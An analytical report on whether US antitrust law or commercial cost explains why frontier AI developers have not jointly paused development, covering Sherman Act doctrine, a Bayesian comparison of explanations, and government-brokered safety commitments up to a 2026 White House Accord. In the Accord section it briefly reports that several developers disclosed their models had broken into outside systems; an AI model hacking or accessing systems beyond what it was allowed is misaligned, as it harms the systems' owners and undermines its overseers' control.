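# What AI Developers Have and Have Not Coordinated On, and What It Shows About Antitrust

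## Antitrust law and the companies involved

Frontier developers are the companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level. They compete hard, but they have also signed joint safety commitments, exchanged information about threats and tested each other's models. Nobody has shown that they ever jointly paused development, capped their computing power or followed an agreed release schedule. One explanation is antitrust law (called competition law in most other countries), which restricts agreements between rival firms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2026 that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request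 for an exemption a ruse. Changing the law might let the companies slow down together if the law is what stops them, but if the real obstacle is money, an exemption would mostly give a few large firms permission to collude.

### The companies and how they compete

The leading American developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Google's Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok. They sell much the same products: subscriptions to chat assistants, access to models for other software companies, and tools for programming and office work. They also compete for the same small pool of researchers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a report that Meta hired one Apple specialist with a pay package of more than $200 million. The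 Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, uses Stanford University figures to put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion for 2025.

Investment on that scale rewards speed. When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Another safety researcher who left OpenAI that year argued that even a developer that wants to be careful faces rivals that can cut corners to catch up, so everyone speeds up. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but still expect to lose if it slows down alone.

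Because only a few companies are involved, they can negotiate an agreement far more easily than fifty could. But an agreement among them could also control most of the market, which makes antitrust enforcers suspicious of it.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 federal statute, declares illegal "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only, because every contract restrains the people who sign it and a literal reading would outlaw nearly all business. The U.S. Supreme Court conceded in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that Section 1 "cannot mean what it says". A plaintiff therefore has to prove that separate firms made an agreement and that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably.

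An agreement does not have to be signed to count under antitrust law. The Justice Department's manual, which Felstead quotes, describes it as an "understanding or meeting of the minds" between at least two actual or potential competitors. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that the conspiracy is itself the offence, whether or not anyone acts on it. Two developers whose executives privately agreed to hold back their next models could therefore have broken the law on the day they agreed, even if both released the models on time.

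The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986) that a single firm's restraint brings no liability under Section 1 without an agreement, even if it has the same economic effect as a joint restraint. Other provisions deal with a single firm that abuses monopoly power. Under Section 1, a developer may therefore stop training a model because its own tests alarm it. Its rivals may see this and stop too, since courts do not treat parallel behaviour as an agreement merely because each firm is watching the others.

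Conduct that falls in between is harder to judge. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting would presumably require the other company's consent, which would make it an agreement. Public statements are also hard to judge, and the subscribers who sued four developers in September 2026 based their complaint on them.

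### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once a court finds an agreement, it has to decide how closely to examine it. Under the per se rule, courts condemn some kinds of agreement without hearing any justification, because those kinds are so reliably harmful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, lists price fixing, bid rigging and market division as the clearest examples. In *Socony-Vacuum*, the defendants could not defend themselves by showing that their prices were fair or that competition in their industry had become ruinous.

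Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. According to the FTC's guidance, this analysis considers the nature of the agreement, the harm it could cause, and whether it is reasonably necessary to achieve benefits for competition. The oldest example is an English case from 1711, in which a man sold his bakery and promised the buyer not to compete nearby for a limited time. The promise cost the neighbourhood a possible second baker, but nobody would have paid much for the business without it, and the court upheld it.

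The rule of reason is narrower than its name suggests, because it considers only an agreement's effect on competition. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Professional Engineers* that a judge may not ask whether competition in the industry serves the public interest. A defendant can argue that an agreement leads to a better product or makes a new one possible, but not that the world would be better off with less competition.

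### Where four kinds of cooperation fall

*Standard-setting* carries low legal exposure, meaning that antitrust liability is unlikely and would probably be small. The FTC describes dealings through standard-setting organisations and trade associations as often procompetitive. The federal National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a standards development organisation's standards work. *Professional Engineers* notes that lower courts had upheld restraints on how a firm's product reaches the market where they protected people from harm and did not damage competition. But the exposure depends on what the standard requires. A common test for dangerous capabilities sets out how each developer measures its own model, while an agreement that nobody releases a model before a set date is a limit on output, even if it is called a standard.

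The same statute also covers *joint research* ventures for experiments, testing and exchanging research information. Felstead thinks it would probably protect developers that designed safety tests together or exchanged technical benchmarks. But the protection applies to firms "making or performing a contract", so looser collaboration may fall outside it. It also excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, as well as exchanges of price and sales data that the venture does not reasonably need.

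The antitrust risk of *information exchange* depends on what companies share. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, argues that sharing non-economic data is unlikely to raise competitive concerns, and a description of a new attack on a model's safeguards seems to fit that description. In 2015, Congress exempted exchanges of cyber threat indicators from the antitrust laws. Planned release dates and future prices are much riskier to share, because rivals who know them can coordinate without agreeing to anything. Giving a rival access to an unreleased model for safety testing also carries some risk because, as Felstead observes, the rival may learn something about the developer's commercial plans. Overall, the risk from information exchange is low to medium, and companies can keep it near the low end by carefully limiting what they exchange.

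Antitrust exposure becomes high with *output restriction*, which is any agreement between competitors to make, develop or sell less than they otherwise would. The Supreme Court has said that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements per se. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has exactly this form, though the risk varies with its design. Per se condemnation isn't certain, because courts sometimes decline to apply the rule to an arrangement they have little experience with, or in an industry where the product could not exist without some agreement among competitors. Sports leagues are the standard example of such an industry, since teams have to agree on the rules before they can play. A verified pause in AI development would certainly be new to judges, but it is harder to argue that AI products could not exist without one.

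Most of the safety cooperation that researchers propose is therefore the kind courts tend to tolerate. Felstead expects that most collaborations would survive a challenge under the rule of reason, even though he believes legal uncertainty deters the companies. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

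### Why safety may fail as a defence

*Professional Engineers* is the main reason to doubt that a court would make an exception for an agreement whose purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from discussing fees with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the Society argued that price competition would lead to deceptively low bids and then to inferior work that endangered the public. The trial court made no finding on whether this was true, because it considered the question unnecessary. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ruling against the Society and called its argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

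The Court's reasoning applies closely to AI. It noted that the ban could protect the public only by keeping fees up. Similarly, a joint pause makes time for safety work only by keeping new models off the market, so its benefit depends on restraining competition. The Court also refused to treat dangerous products as special. It said that cars, drugs and aircraft components can all kill people, and that exceptions for such goods would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that believes competition is too dangerous for it has to ask Congress for an exemption, which Congress has granted before, for instance to farm cooperatives and insurers.

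Felstead suggests that a court might look more favorably on an AI pause with outside monitoring and a clear trigger, because AI's risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. That is possible, but in 1978 the Court had already considered harm "to the public at large" and still struck down the Society's ban. A better argument may be that the Court struck down only a blanket ban, which applied to every project, simple or complicated, and to every client, expert or novice. It left the Society free to seek approval for a rule more closely confined to preventing deceptive bids, and two justices declined to join the broad reasoning because they thought it left too little room for professional ethics. A short pause tied to one specific danger would be easier to defend than a general slowdown, though no developer can be confident that it would win.

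### Official encouragement and legal mandate

Companies that cooperate at the government's request are not necessarily safe from antitrust law, as *Socony-Vacuum* shows. In the 1930s a group of oil companies organised a programme to buy surplus gasoline in the Midwest and so support its price. A jury convicted them. They had wanted to show that federal officials encouraged the programme, at a time when the National Industrial Recovery Act let industries adopt codes of conduct with the President's approval. The companies had never obtained that approval. The U.S. Supreme Court held that even if government employees had known of the scheme and "winked at" it, they could not have conferred immunity, because Congress had laid down the only procedure for obtaining it. The Act had also expired in June 1935, while the buying continued into 1936, and the Court said that even a valid approval would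 not have outlived the Act.

An invitation from the White House therefore does not exempt AI developers from antitrust law. An administration that urged companies to make a promise is unlikely to prosecute them for keeping it, but later officials might, and other parties can sue.

Antitrust law treats a binding legal requirement differently from a voluntary agreement. In *Fisher v. Berkeley*, landlords argued that a Californian city's rent ceilings amounted to price fixing. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a voluntary agreement among landlords to hold rents down would have been illegal even if they meant to help tenants, and that the ordinance affected the market in much the same way. But the city had imposed the ceilings and the landlords had to comply, so there was no meeting of minds and therefore no conspiracy. By the same logic, if Congress required every developer to stop work when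 a model crossed a specified threshold, the developers could all stop at once without violating Section 1.

The government does have to make the decision, though. *Fisher* distinguished earlier cases in which state law enforced prices that private firms had chosen, as when California required wine merchants to follow price schedules filed by producers. The Court calls such arrangements hybrid, and Section 1 can still apply to them. It might therefore apply to a state law that ordered developers to obey whatever limits they had agreed on among themselves, but it should not apply to one under which a public agency set the limits.

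### Who can sue

The Justice Department and the FTC can bring civil antitrust cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents under federal law or enforce their states' antitrust laws. Private parties can also sue, and they bring most antitrust cases.

A private plaintiff who proves an injury recovers treble damages (three times the loss) plus lawyers' fees. If an unlawful delay cost a class of subscribers $100 million, the defendants would owe them $300 million before fees. The legal publisher FindLaw notes that the threat of treble damages and the expense of a defence often deter companies more than the threat of criminal penalties does. This also limits the assurance the federal government can offer without legislation, because a Justice Department statement that it does not plan to challenge an arrangement binds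 neither a state attorney general nor a customer. Felstead describes the decision facing a developer's general counsel as whether to risk years of litigation over an agreement that might turn out to be lawful. That worry is real, but how much it deters a company depends on how badly the company wants the agreement.

### European competition law

The same companies sell in Europe, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements to limit "technical development", a phrase that fits a joint pause fairly well. Article 101 leaves more room than Section 1 for a defence based on progress. An agreement can stand if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition. European rules are also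 fairly favourable to joint research. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, has urged US agencies to protect research collaborations below a 25 percent market share, with a two-year grace period modelled on the EU framework. These rules do not suggest that Brussels has much sympathy for a slowdown, and in September 2026 the EU's top antitrust enforcer took the view that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

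## What each explanation predicts

The antitrust explanation for the missing joint pause is that frontier developers would slow down together if the law let them. The cost explanation is that they would not slow down even if it were legal, because they would lose revenue and market position. A joint pause is unlikely under either explanation, so the fact that nobody has found one is weak evidence for choosing between them. More useful evidence comes from cooperation that is legally risky but costs developers little, or that is legally safe but costs them a lot. Identifying these cases requires rating each form of cooperation separately for legal risk and for cost.

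### Rating legal exposure and commercial cost

Legal exposure is the likelihood and size of the antitrust liability that a form of cooperation could bring. Commercial cost is the revenue, market position or speed that a company gives up by taking part. Commercial cost has an extra level for cooperation that makes money for the companies involved.

| Level | Legal exposure | Commercial cost |
|---|---|---|
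| Negative | Does not apply | The company gains, for instance because cooperation protects its revenue |
| Low | There is no agreement, a statute protects the conduct, or a court would very probably uphold it under the rule of reason | Staff time and modest disclosure, with no effect on what the company sells or when |
| Medium | A court would probably apply the rule of reason, but the result would depend on details such as how much commercial information changes hands | Rivals learn something useful, a product slips by weeks, or safety work takes computing power away from products |
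| High | Courts ordinarily condemn this kind of agreement per se, or a plaintiff could plausibly argue that they should | The company stops or substantially delays its main products or research |

Legal exposure can change a lot while commercial cost stays the same. Felstead compares several designs for a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Exposure is low if each developer decides for itself whether to stop, but high if they sign a contract to stop whenever one of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Having each developer sign separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. A statutory pause carries no exposure. But a three-month stop that every developer observed would cost each of them about the same revenue under any of these designs.

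A company's lawyers may see more risk than a court would later find, and the risk they see is what deters the company. Felstead argued in Lawfare in March 2026 that the mere perception that enforcers might act can deter risk-averse companies. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert opposed an exemption but accepted that going without one "risks chilling procompetitive conduct". The possible gap between perceived and actual risk makes the antitrust explanation hard to refute, because its defenders can always suppose that lawyers saw more risk than the law warranted. The exposure ratings therefore follow the law as a well-informed lawyer would read it, and any claim that companies feared more than that needs separate evidence.

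The cost ratings depend on how the industry makes money. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) finds that training a leading model has a high fixed cost, while each additional use costs very little. A company that holds back a finished model has already spent much of the money and gives up high-margin revenue. The paper also finds large first-mover advantages, although keeping them takes continued spending on marketing and distribution.

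One company can lose more than another from the same act. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, the company was ahead in the race and preparing to go public after two profitable quarters. A leader could lose a lot of revenue by stopping, but it benefits if everyone stops while it is ahead.

The rater has to settle both ratings before looking at what the companies did. Otherwise, they might call a form of cooperation cheap because companies took it up, which would make the cost explanation impossible to disprove.

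### Why a missing pause settles little

An agreement to stop training or hold back products rates high on legal risk, because it restricts output, and on commercial cost, because it stops the work that brings in customers and investment. A company would avoid it whether it cared only about legal risk or only about money.

One might object that output restrictions are usually profitable, which is why antitrust law forbids them. Oil producers that together pump less can charge more. AI developers that slowed down together could likewise keep selling their current models while spending less on training new ones. Hanley and Rao's charge that the exemption request is a ruse fits this view, as does the Trump administration's description of the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

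The objection has some force for a mild slowdown that covers every serious competitor. It is weaker for a full stop, because developers outside the agreement could take the customers and because the companies and their investors have already paid for computing capacity in the expectation of growth. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40 percent of the U.S. stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A high cost rating is therefore reasonable for a full stop but less certain for a mild slowdown. If a mild slowdown would be profitable, the cost explanation predicts that companies would already have tried it, and their failure to do so would be evidence that the law deters them.

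### Cases that separate the explanations

*Risky but profitable cooperation* is the most direct test. If cost drives companies' decisions, they should go ahead because they gain. If antitrust does, they should hold back or first ask the government for protection. The most likely example is sharing information about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which can cheaply copy much of the other model's ability. If companies shared this information despite a real legal risk, that would weaken the claim that their lawyers veto anything risky. It would not show how the lawyers would treat a joint pause, because they might accept a moderate risk for a large gain but still refuse a severe one.

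*Safe but costly cooperation* is the opposite case, and it tests the same claims. Felstead's list of possible collaborations includes pooling computing power for safety work and telling rivals about safety incidents and near misses. These efforts are probably lawful, but they have commercial costs, because the computing power could have gone into products and rivals learn from an incident report where a product is weak. The Chamber's expert who acknowledged the chilling effect also thought that a standard-setting organisation might address safety concerns under existing law. If companies neglect work of this kind, antitrust is a poor excuse. But their neglect counts against the antitrust explanation only if the work was worth doing, because companies also skip cooperation that would achieve nothing.

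*Costly acts that a firm may lawfully take alone* seem to offer an even simpler test, though not a conclusive one. A developer that delays its own model without consulting anyone has no exposure under Section 1, so the law cannot explain a refusal to delay alone. But a developer that refuses to delay alone may still be willing to delay with others.

Suppose two developers each value the outcome at 2 if both carry on and at 3 if both stop, while a developer that stops alone gets 0. Neither will stop without some assurance that the other will too. Whether they would stop together depends on what a developer gets by carrying on while the other stops. If it gets 4, each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to stop would collapse unless someone enforced it. If it gets only 2.5, perhaps because it fears where its own unchecked work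 might lead, each will stop as long as it trusts the other to stop too.

Anthropic has described itself as this more cooperative kind of company. It said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Antitrust law could matter a great deal to such a company, because it threatens the agreement that would let the company trust its rivals. But a conditional promise doesn't require Anthropic to do anything until the condition is met. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus thinks Anthropic wants people to discuss an option that it does not plan to take.

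Smaller steps avoid much of this difficulty. A delay of a few days or a larger safety budget gives rivals little advantage, so a company that refuses such a step can hardly blame them. Some companies have already acted alone. OpenAI paused its own model training after a security breach in July 2026, and part of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) covers voluntary actions by Anthropic. These examples show that a company can accept some disadvantage without an agreement, though it might still not accept the disadvantage of a long pause.

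*Behaviour after legal risk falls* would be the best test, because the companies stay the same and only the law changes. If antitrust is the obstacle, a joint slowdown should follow soon after an exemption. If cost is the obstacle, companies should keep racing, or use the exemption only for profitable cooperation. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported one attempt to create an exemption, but Congress had enacted none by September 2026, when subscribers sued the developers.

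Legal uncertainty increased in December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some kinds of collaboration the agencies would presume lawful. OpenAI and Anthropic still tested each other's models in 2025. This is only weak evidence against the antitrust explanation, because testing models that are already public carried little legal risk with or without the guidelines.

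### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much each observation should count. One starts with the odds between two explanations and multiplies them by the ratio of the probabilities that each explanation gave to what happened:

odds for cost after the evidence = odds for cost before × (probability under cost ÷ probability under antitrust)

These numbers are invented to show the method. Suppose someone starts with even odds between the cost and antitrust explanations, and assigns a probability of 0.95 to there being no joint pause under either one. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the absence of a pause, however striking, leaves the odds even. If companies then share risky but profitable information, which had a probability of 0.8 under the cost explanation and 0.4 under the antitrust explanation, the ratio is 2. The odds become 2 to 1 in favor of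 the cost explanation, which is a probability of about 67 percent.

| Observation and assumption | Probability under cost | Probability under antitrust | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| No joint pause, and a pause would be costly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 to 1 |
| No joint pause, though a pause would be profitable | 0.60 | 0.95 | About 1.6 to 1 for antitrust |
| Risky sharing happens | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 to 1 for cost |
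| Risky sharing happens, and lawyers tolerate moderate risk | 0.80 | 0.70 | About 1.1 to 1 for cost |
| Risky sharing happens, and lawyers are very strict | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 to 1 for cost |
| Risky sharing does not happen | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 to 1 for antitrust |

The result depends heavily on how strict one thinks the lawyers are. An example of risky sharing is strong evidence for the cost explanation if they are very strict, but it hardly matters if they tolerate moderate risk. The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began at 4 to 1 for the antitrust explanation would still favour it by 2 to 1 after learning of the sharing.

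A second example of risky sharing would double the odds again only if it were independent of the first. It usually won't be, because the same few companies take part and their lawyers probably judge both exchanges the same way.

### Other explanations

The calculation compares only two explanations, but others could also explain the absence of a pause. One is that companies cannot verify compliance. The Anthropic statement quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* says that a credible pause would need systems to confirm that other developers had stopped and to prevent a bad actor from using the pause to "jump ahead in secret". Scientific American notes that the scale of the computing infrastructure behind frontier models makes a slowdown harder to monitor.

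The difficulty of verifying compliance could explain why there is no joint pause in training or cap on computing power, because a company can hide a training run. It is a worse explanation for the absence of a shared release schedule, since everyone can see when a rival launches a product. Felstead observes that verification, along with other features that would make a pause work, such as notification duties and consequences for defection, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

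The companies may also have *disagreed about the risk*. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked every developer to pause the training of its most powerful models for six months. None did. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow, but some may have thought a pause unnecessary. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had become convinced of the need to slow capabilities only "over the last few months". According to Axios, the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism was Anthropic, on June 4, 2026. Antitrust law can be decisive only when companies want to make an agreement, so we can learn little about its effect from the years before they wanted one.

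*Rivals outside the deal* are another possible obstacle. American companies and officials fear that slowing down would let Chinese developers take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* compares Anthropic's proposal to arms control, because it would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic pacing would slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. But Chinese developers also do their own research, so they could still take the lead. If outside rivals are the main obstacle, this explanation predicts that American developers would oppose a domestic law requiring them all to stop, even though obeying it would carry no antitrust risk.

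*Government opposition* became an obvious obstacle in September 2026. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that within days of Amodei's essay, President Trump had rejected the idea, Chinese state media had called it an American containment strategy, and European governments had said that halting AI was not an option. According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (PBS News, 2026), Trump accepted that some regulation was needed but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that his allies called the concerns overblown or self-serving.

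A company that sells to the government, or wants its help with permits and export rules, may avoid a slowdown for these reasons alone. But the administration also runs the Justice Department, so its hostility makes an antitrust case more likely too. Even if the President's remarks are dismissed, those of the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, still matter. He doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. None of these statements can explain why there was no pause in 2023 or 2024.

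### When both constraints bind

Legal risk and commercial cost can both be obstacles, so it helps to ask what would happen if one were removed. Let B be the value a company places on a joint pause, C the pause's commercial cost to the company, and L its expected legal cost. The company will join only if B is greater than C + L. An exemption that reduces L to zero changes the company's decision only if B is greater than C but less than C + L.

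Suppose a company sees a 20 percent chance of paying $300 million in damages, an expected legal cost of $60 million. If the pause would also cost it $1 billion in lost business, an exemption matters only if the company values the pause at between $1 billion and $1.06 billion. If the lost business comes to $50 million, the legal risk more than doubles the cost of joining, and an exemption is much more likely to matter. But if the company values the pause at only $40 million, either cost alone is enough to keep it out, so removing just one would not change its decision.

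The actual legal risk is harder to put into dollars. Damages would probably grow with the length of the pause, and executives may fear a criminal investigation or years of litigation more than the expected cost alone would explain. A small chance of a very bad outcome could therefore deter a company even when the expected cost seems small compared with its revenue.

### What the public record leaves out

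Cooperation can happen without outsiders knowing. Stan reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, disclosed in September 2026 that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The complaint in the lawsuit that followed cited no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes, so it gives little idea of what else the companies may have discussed.

The gaps are unlikely to be random, because companies have the most reason to hide the cooperation that carries the most legal risk. The public record therefore probably makes them look more cautious about antitrust than they are. Suppose, in the example above, that risky sharing comes to light only half the time. Seeing it still moves even odds to 2 to 1 for the cost explanation, because both probabilities are halved, to 0.4 and 0.2. But the probability of not seeing it rises to 0.6 under cost and 0.8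 under antitrust, so not seeing it moves even odds only to 4 to 3 for the antitrust explanation, instead of 3 to 1.

Secrecy would also hide the best evidence for the antitrust explanation, such as a memo in which a company's lawyers told it to abandon a joint pause. Legal privilege normally keeps such advice confidential. Companies also have reason to keep their doubts private, because the subscribers cite public questions about whether coordination was lawful in their complaint as proof that the companies understood the risk. If the case goes far enough, the plaintiffs could obtain emails and meeting notes, though probably not the lawyers' advice.

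## Commitments brokered by governments

A brokered commitment is a set of voluntary promises that several developers make at a government's invitation. Leading developers have signed several since 2023, and these offer a partial test of the antitrust explanation. A company that fears prosecution for making agreements with its rivals should fear it less when officials have called the meeting. If antitrust were the main obstacle, companies might promise more in front of a government than to each other in private. They might even accept limits on the pace of development, computing power or release dates.

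### The White House commitments of July 2023

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies themselves asked for a second meeting, on cybersecurity, according to the official announcement reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. On 21 July the White House announced promises from those four, Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. Eight more companies joined that September, as recorded in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in 2024.

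There were eight commitments. The companies promised to:

- have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses before release
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish their models' capabilities and limitations
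- research risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change

Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments explicitly target frontier models. But a company only had to test such a model. It did not have to keep the model off the market, whatever the tests showed, and the commitments did not limit computing power or the speed of development.

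Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The closest thing to a sanction is that the FTC can in principle treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), describes the promises as consistent with existing law and meant to last until regulation covers the same issues, so it gave the companies no antitrust exemption.

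The promises carried little legal exposure or commercial cost. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described all of them except watermarking as relatively easy to fulfil and said some companies might already be doing so.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The British and South Korean governments obtained the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China.

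Each company promised to assess its models' risks, to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below the thresholds, as quoted in THE Journal's *16 Companies Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024). None of the other three texts limits development as plainly.

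Each company sets its own thresholds, though. Suppose one company says it will stop if a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, and another says it will stop only if a model can design a new one. If both companies' latest models can do the first but not the second, and no safeguard fixes the problem, the first company has to stop to keep its commitment, while the second can carry on without breaking its own.

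This arrangement also keeps legal exposure low, even though sixteen competitors promising not to develop something sounds like an output restriction. No company's duty depends on what another does, and the companies never agreed on a common stopping point. The commercial cost is also low until a model crosses a threshold, when it could become very high.

The commitments cover risks "before and during training", and *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists what a company could disclose at that stage, including the location and ownership of its computing clusters, the total computing power available in each, and how many weeks or months evaluators will have for their tests. Giving these details to a government carries little antitrust risk, but giving them to rivals carries more, because rivals could use them to estimate the size of the company's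 next model and when it might appear.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024) leaves enforcement to the signatories, who are to hold themselves accountable by reviewing their own governance and assigning staff and resources to it.

### The EU Code of Practice of 2025

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, which offers one way to show compliance with the mandatory rules for general-purpose AI models in the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way.

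The safety chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold determines which developers have extra duties but does not cap anyone's computing power. A signatory defines in advance which risks it would accept, and proceeds with development or release only if the model's risks meet that standard. Otherwise it must act, for instance by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. It must also report serious incidents quickly, within two days if a model is involved in a severe disruption of critical infrastructure.

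From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The other three texts are not backed by any comparable penalty.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and measures that went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts of the rules harmful to innovation. Neither company's objection was about antitrust. The Code creates little antitrust risk because each signatory makes its promises to a public authority, not to its rivals. The commercial burden is moderate, since the paperwork is substantial and a bad risk assessment can delay a product.

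### The White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump hosted the heads of the main American AI companies on 29 September 2026, after some of them called for slower development and several disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the Accord's signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. "Super intelligence" in the Accord's name is the president's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the three earlier texts, did not sign this one, and it is unclear whether they declined or were not asked.

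The document itself has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and then sets out four layers of controls and audits. The wording here follows the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026):

1. *Internal controls.* Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
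2. *An empowered internal team.* A team inside the company makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. *Outside auditors.* An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls are "operating as intended".
4. *Board oversight.* An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

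The outside auditor checks whether the controls work "as intended", meaning as the company designed them, so a company that set modest goals for them could pass. No layer requires anyone to judge whether a model is safe enough to train further or release, and the Accord doesn't give the auditor or the committee an explicit power to stop training or release. It also doesn't mention pace or computing power.

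The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices through their planned standards body. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. For now the Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for breaking it. Companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei signed but told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

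| Text | Enforcement | Limit on pace, compute or release | Legal exposure | Commercial cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | None specific to the text | None; companies test before release | Low | Low |
| Seoul, 2024 | Each company's own governance | Each company stops if it cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | Low | Low, but high if a model crosses a threshold |
| EU Code, 2025 | Fines under the AI Act | Each company proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable | Low | Medium |
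| White House Accord, 2026 | None; "morally binding" | None | Low | Low |

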